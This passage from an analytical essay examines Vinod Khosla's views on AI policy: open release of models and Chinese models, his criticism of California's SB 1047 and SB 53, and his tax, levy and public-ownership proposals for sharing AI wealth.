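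The policy he praised has also changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department pushed staff to approve the exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that by the end of November, the administration was tightening controls, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had people asking whether the government was doing enough. Khosla's praise in March is weak evidence of which of these policies he prefers.

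### Chinese models in American companies

The House committees' report, published in November 2026, finds that American businesses already use Chinese downloadable models widely, which is close to what Khosla fears. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, as companies that used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committee chairs compare the models to telephone-network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars.

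CNAS (2026), a security think tank, argues that dependence on Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing to exploit it. This supports Khosla's diagnosis, but the ban on open release he supports would not remove any Chinese models from American servers. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, companies choose these models for their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation. The committee says the United States has no competitive open alternative, and its first recommendation is to build one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models advanced in Congress in September. Khosla has no known response to the report or the bill.

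His proposal did not cause the shortage, since no such ban is in force and American companies have chosen to keep their best models closed. The proposal could leave room for an American alternative. If the best Chinese open models are some months behind the frontier, an American company could release an equally good model without giving China anything new. To allow this, Khosla would have to define "state of the art" by comparison with what China already has.

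His Stanford argument has a more serious problem. If foreigners can take an openly released technology without adopting the values behind it, then Airbnb can use a Chinese model without importing Chinese politics, and these models are less of a threat. If open models do carry influence, the United States gives some up by withholding its own. Khosla could answer that a leader loses more by publishing than a follower does. That is a good answer where secrecy matters most, as in military technology, but a weaker one in the competition for customers, many of whom evidently want models they can download and adapt.

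The same problem affects his support for national models. He expects Japan and India to want their own, and he told Rajvanshi that his firm was the first to invest in the idea. This fits his wider aim, since an India with its own AI does not depend on China's, even if American companies lose some sales. But the cheapest way to make a national model is often to adapt an open one, and if the best available are Chinese, Indian developers will be tempted to start with those. A ban on open release would withhold American models from India as well as China. Licensing them to allies could avoid this, but Khosla is not known to have proposed it.

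### Regulation by another name

The security measures Khosla supports against China are a form of regulation, and they require officials to make difficult technical judgements. He can fairly say, though, that rules against one security threat differ from rules on AI in general.

| Measure | Who must comply | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chipmakers and data-centre companies | Which chips and customers are dangerous |
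| Limit on open release | Every developer of a frontier model | Which models are state of the art, and for how long |
| Required cyber protection | Every developer of a frontier model | Whether a company could keep out foreign spies |
| Ban on foreign research offices | Foreign companies | What counts as AI research |

Khosla's doubts about government's competence and speed apply especially to a limit on state-of-the-art models, because officials would have to keep redefining the state of the art. He also welcomed a delay of a month or two for security vetting. A safety test of the same length would reduce the United States' lead no more than the vetting would, and the same officials could carry out both.

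The limit on open release would also help OpenAI, in which Khosla holds a valuable stake. If customers can run an equally good open model for less than OpenAI charges, OpenAI must cut its price or offer something extra. A law forbidding American companies to publish such models would ease that pressure. In 2024 the main loser would have been Meta, which was then releasing its best models openly. Strict security requirements would also favour OpenAI, since a large company can afford them more easily than a start-up.

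Chinese developers now supply much of OpenAI's cheap competition, and an American ban on open release would not apply to them. OpenAI would therefore gain more from a ban if Congress also restricted Chinese models. The House chairs want to keep those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Khosla may be sincere about China and still profit from these measures. The vetting he described to Joaquin would favour OpenAI less than a flat ban would, because rivals could still publish any model that passed.

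## What he has said about particular laws and proposals

Khosla never defines "aggressive" regulation, but his reactions to particular measures give some idea of what he means. The only set of AI safety rules he is known to have praised is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its strictest provisions applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers had to tell the federal government that they were training such a model, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. They did not need a licence, and the order gave officials no power to block a release.

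Khosla told Rajvanshi that the order was balanced partly because "many, many people had input into that process". President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Khosla endorsed Trump's AI policy in March 2026, even though it had begun with the repeal of rules he liked. He may have thought the order harmless rather than necessary, but he is not known to have commented on the revocation.

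### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, drew on Biden's order, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. It used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added the condition that the computing had cost more than $100 million. Cheaper models adapted from a covered one could also count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, describes the covered models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

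Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

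The bill defined critical harms narrowly. They included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other threats to public safety of similar gravity.

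The state's attorney general could seek penalties only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. In the June version, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Such fines would not ruin a large AI company, though courts could also award damages to victims.

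Over the summer, legislators softened the bill by dropping a planned enforcement division and replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the standard that Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024) describes. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, so developers could already face lawsuits for failing it. The committee, which supported the bill, argued that the requirements were "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do. If those claims were true, the bill would have delayed developers very little.

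Anthropic and Elon Musk supported the amended bill, while OpenAI argued that regulating AI was best left to the federal government, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

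### The quarrel with Wiener

A month after the veto, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco, Khosla called Wiener "clueless" about AI's national security dangers, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's newsletter summary *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author* (2024). He argued that a state legislator lacked the expertise to deal with global risks, though he praised Wiener's work on housing. Wiener called the remarks arrogant and said he had worked on the bill with leading AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton.

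Hinton's help answers the charge that Wiener did not understand AI, but it is a weaker answer on national security, since Hinton is a computer scientist with no special knowledge of intelligence or military matters. Khosla's complaint that a state should not handle national security is reasonable. Defence is a federal responsibility, state officials rarely see classified intelligence, and fifty different state laws could burden developers more than one federal law. California's rules would also have reached far beyond the state, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there (The Nation, 2024).

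Wiener agreed that AI safety "should be handled at the federal level", Fortune (2024) reports, but said Congress had such a poor record of regulating technology that California should lead. Newsom didn't accept Khosla's objection either, writing in his veto message that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

The bill would also have required less of California than Khosla's criticism suggests, and the state would not have had to run a counter-intelligence service. Developers would have written the safety plans, outside auditors would have checked them, and the attorney general would have sued when something went badly wrong. States already do similar work with chemical plants, which can also be terrorist targets.

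Khosla's remark also implies that Wiener was worried about the wrong danger. The newsletter doesn't attribute that claim to him directly, but it would fit his complaint in December 2023 that "the doomers are focusing on the wrong risks" (Fortune, 2023). The committee's analysis gives this some support. It begins with an open letter that mentions human extinction, and one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risks.

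The bill's list of harms begins with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which are national security dangers by any normal definition. A rogue AI is only one item on the list. Khosla's objection would hold only if the danger he had in mind was China's economic rise, which no state can do much about.

Several of the bill's provisions were close to things Khosla has asked for himself.

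| SB 1047 | Khosla's own position |
|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Off switches should become compulsory after testing |
| Developers must protect models against theft | Cyber defence should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI |
| Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The government should ban open release of state-of-the-art models |
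| Data centres must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | The United States should keep state-of-the-art training out of China's reach |

Khosla's call for compulsory off switches is similar to SB 1047, strikingly so because he published it on 20 September 2024, while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. However, the bill required a way to shut a model down to be in place before training began, whereas Khosla wants time to test off switches first.

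The bill might have helped Khosla against his usual opponents on open release. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI", and partners at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, also opposed it, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. LeCun was exaggerating, since the shutdown duty did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded. But a company would have had to consider carefully whether to publish a model that could help someone build a weapon. Khosla had spent much of that year lobbying for a stricter limit on open release than the bill's.

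Khosla could still oppose SB 1047 without contradicting himself. He might accept these duties from the federal government but not from California, or he might accept reporting requirements like those in Biden's order but not liability. His reported remarks fit the first explanation better, though he has not said whether he would support a federal version of the bill.

### SB 53, preemption and a ban on superintelligence

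Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) contrasts this approach with SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. California's AI companies have continued to release more capable models since then, so a state safety law need not cripple the industry. This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, because liability was one of its critics' main fears.

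In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, because a president cannot cancel a state law. Full federal preemption would need an act of Congress, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next generation of AI.

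Khosla does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53, federal preemption, the December 2025 order or the 2026 proposals to ban superintelligence. He insulted Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna in February 2026, but that was months before Sanders's bill for such a ban, so it was not a comment on the bill.

### Taxes and basic income

Khosla wants far more from government in economic policy because he thinks redistribution will keep voters from turning against capitalism and AI. "You can't leave 80% of the population behind," he told Fortune (2026) in March. "They will revoke capitalism if that happens."

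Khosla's plan that month was to tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at the same rates as wages. The money would pay for abolishing federal income tax for people who earn less than $100,000 a year, starting in 2030. Later that month, he told an audience in Washington that about 125 million people would stop paying the tax, Munis reports.

Khosla had changed the plan by June. In a Financial Times article, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), he wrote that the new revenue should go first to people whose work AI had affected. Anything left over would refund the income tax of the roughly 75 million Americans who earn under $75,000. He estimated that this tax comes to about $75 billion a year and that taxing capital gains as income would raise about $400 billion.

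That estimate looks high. The top federal rate is 20% on long-term capital gains and 37% on wages, so the change would bring in at most an extra 17 cents per dollar of gains. Raising $400 billion would take about $2.4 trillion of gains a year, while Americans reported roughly $2 trillion in the boom year of 2021. Investors can also put off selling, and under current law heirs never pay income tax on gains made during the owner's lifetime. Khosla could answer that AI will make capital gains much larger, which is why he wants to tax them.

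Even $400 billion would not be enough if his forecasts about jobs are right. Paying $20,000 a year to 20 million people who lost their jobs would use all of it, leaving nothing for the tax refund. AI that can do 80% of jobs could displace many more people than that. Khosla expects 50 million Americans to find new work by 2035 as "micro-entrepreneurs", with AI handling their accounts and marketing, but they would need the compensation until they did.

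Khosla also proposes a 20% levy after 2030 on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. He expects it to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years. "I'm not a fan of innovation taxes," he writes, but he considers this one necessary if AI shrinks the payrolls that governments now tax.

The levy is hard to reconcile with his argument about China. If it applied to training, American developers would pay a fifth more for computing, which would probably slow them more than writing a safety plan would. Khosla doesn't mention an exemption for training and research, which would largely solve this problem because the levy would then fall on the use of finished models.

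He is less definite about basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* reports that he thinks it will eventually be necessary, but his June plan doesn't include it. He prefers to make services cheap through a federal programme in which AI would provide medical care, tutoring and legal aid for what he says could be a few dollars per citizen. This would help with some large household bills, but not with rent.

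Critics suspect that proposals like these distract from safety. OpenAI published a similar plan in April 2026, which Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). The charge is less convincing against Khosla, who names the taxes he would raise and would have to pay them. But he presents his programme as a way to "accelerate AI" while calming frightened voters, and nothing in it would make a dangerous model safer.

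### A tenth of every public company

At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2025, Khosla suggested that the government take 10% of every corporation and hold the shares in "a national pool for the people" (StrictlyVC, 2025). He said the Trump administration's recent 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel had made him wonder about going further. He was thinking aloud and gave no details, but he has since supported a national fund that owns shares in AI companies.

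To estimate roughly what the pool would pay, suppose that American public companies are worth $70 trillion and pay 1.2% of that in dividends each year, and that the country has 340 million residents. These round figures are close to recent ones.

- A 10% stake would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,600 per resident.
- It would earn $84 billion a year in dividends.
- Each resident would receive about $250 a year.

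A family of four would get $1,000 a year, which would help but would not replace a lost salary. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost nearly 50 times as much. The fund could pay more by selling some of its shares each year. If it spent 4% of its value annually, as many university endowments do, each resident would get a little over $800. Khosla argues that AI will make the economy "hugely deflationary" by 2035, so that a small payment will buy much more, but prices would have to fall very far for $250 to support anyone.

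Sanders has gone further in one direction, with a 2026 bill for public ownership of 50% of AI companies. Half of OpenAI, at its mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion, would be worth about $1,250 per resident. That stake would pay nothing for now, because OpenAI pays no dividends. AI companies would together have to be worth $14 trillion for the public's half to match the $7 trillion in Khosla's pool. Whether they reach that total depends largely on whether giants such as Nvidia and Microsoft count as AI companies. Sanders's approach would give the public a larger share of the gains if AI developers come to dominate the economy, but it is much riskier than owning part of every company.

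Khosla's version was meant to share the wealth from AI, but a stake in "every public company" would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private in October 2025. It would include them once they listed their shares, and the fund he proposed in June 2026 would own AI companies specifically.

He also did not explain how the government would get the shares. Buying them would cost $7 trillion. If companies had to issue new shares to the government for free, existing shareholders, including people with modest pensions, would lose a tenth of their holdings. Yet Khosla strongly opposes a California proposal for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, comparing it to "a junkie" looking for a quick fix. He can fairly say that billionaires can leave California more easily than companies can leave the United States, but a free transfer of shares would also be a one-time tax on wealth, at 10%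 rather than 5%.

Public ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. If it owned a tenth of every listed developer, a ban on selling chips to China or a safety rule that delayed a model would reduce the value of its fund. Voters who received a yearly cheque might object to both.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 Khosla signed "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI and the economy, along with Eric Schmidt, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind, as Deutscher reports. Sixteen Nobel laureates also signed. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) prints the whole text. The statement says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand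 these changes and "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI".

The word "guardrails" appears in a sentence about "the economics of transformative AI", and the statement does not endorse a safety bill or any other specific policy. Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could sign it without contradicting themselves.

The statement brings Khosla close to Sanders, who had argued at a Stanford town hall in February that AI was advancing faster than political and economic systems could absorb, as The American Bazaar (2026) reports. But they disagree about the remedy. Khosla wants to keep developing AI and compensate the people it displaces, and the earliest of the taxes he proposes would not begin until after the 2028 election.
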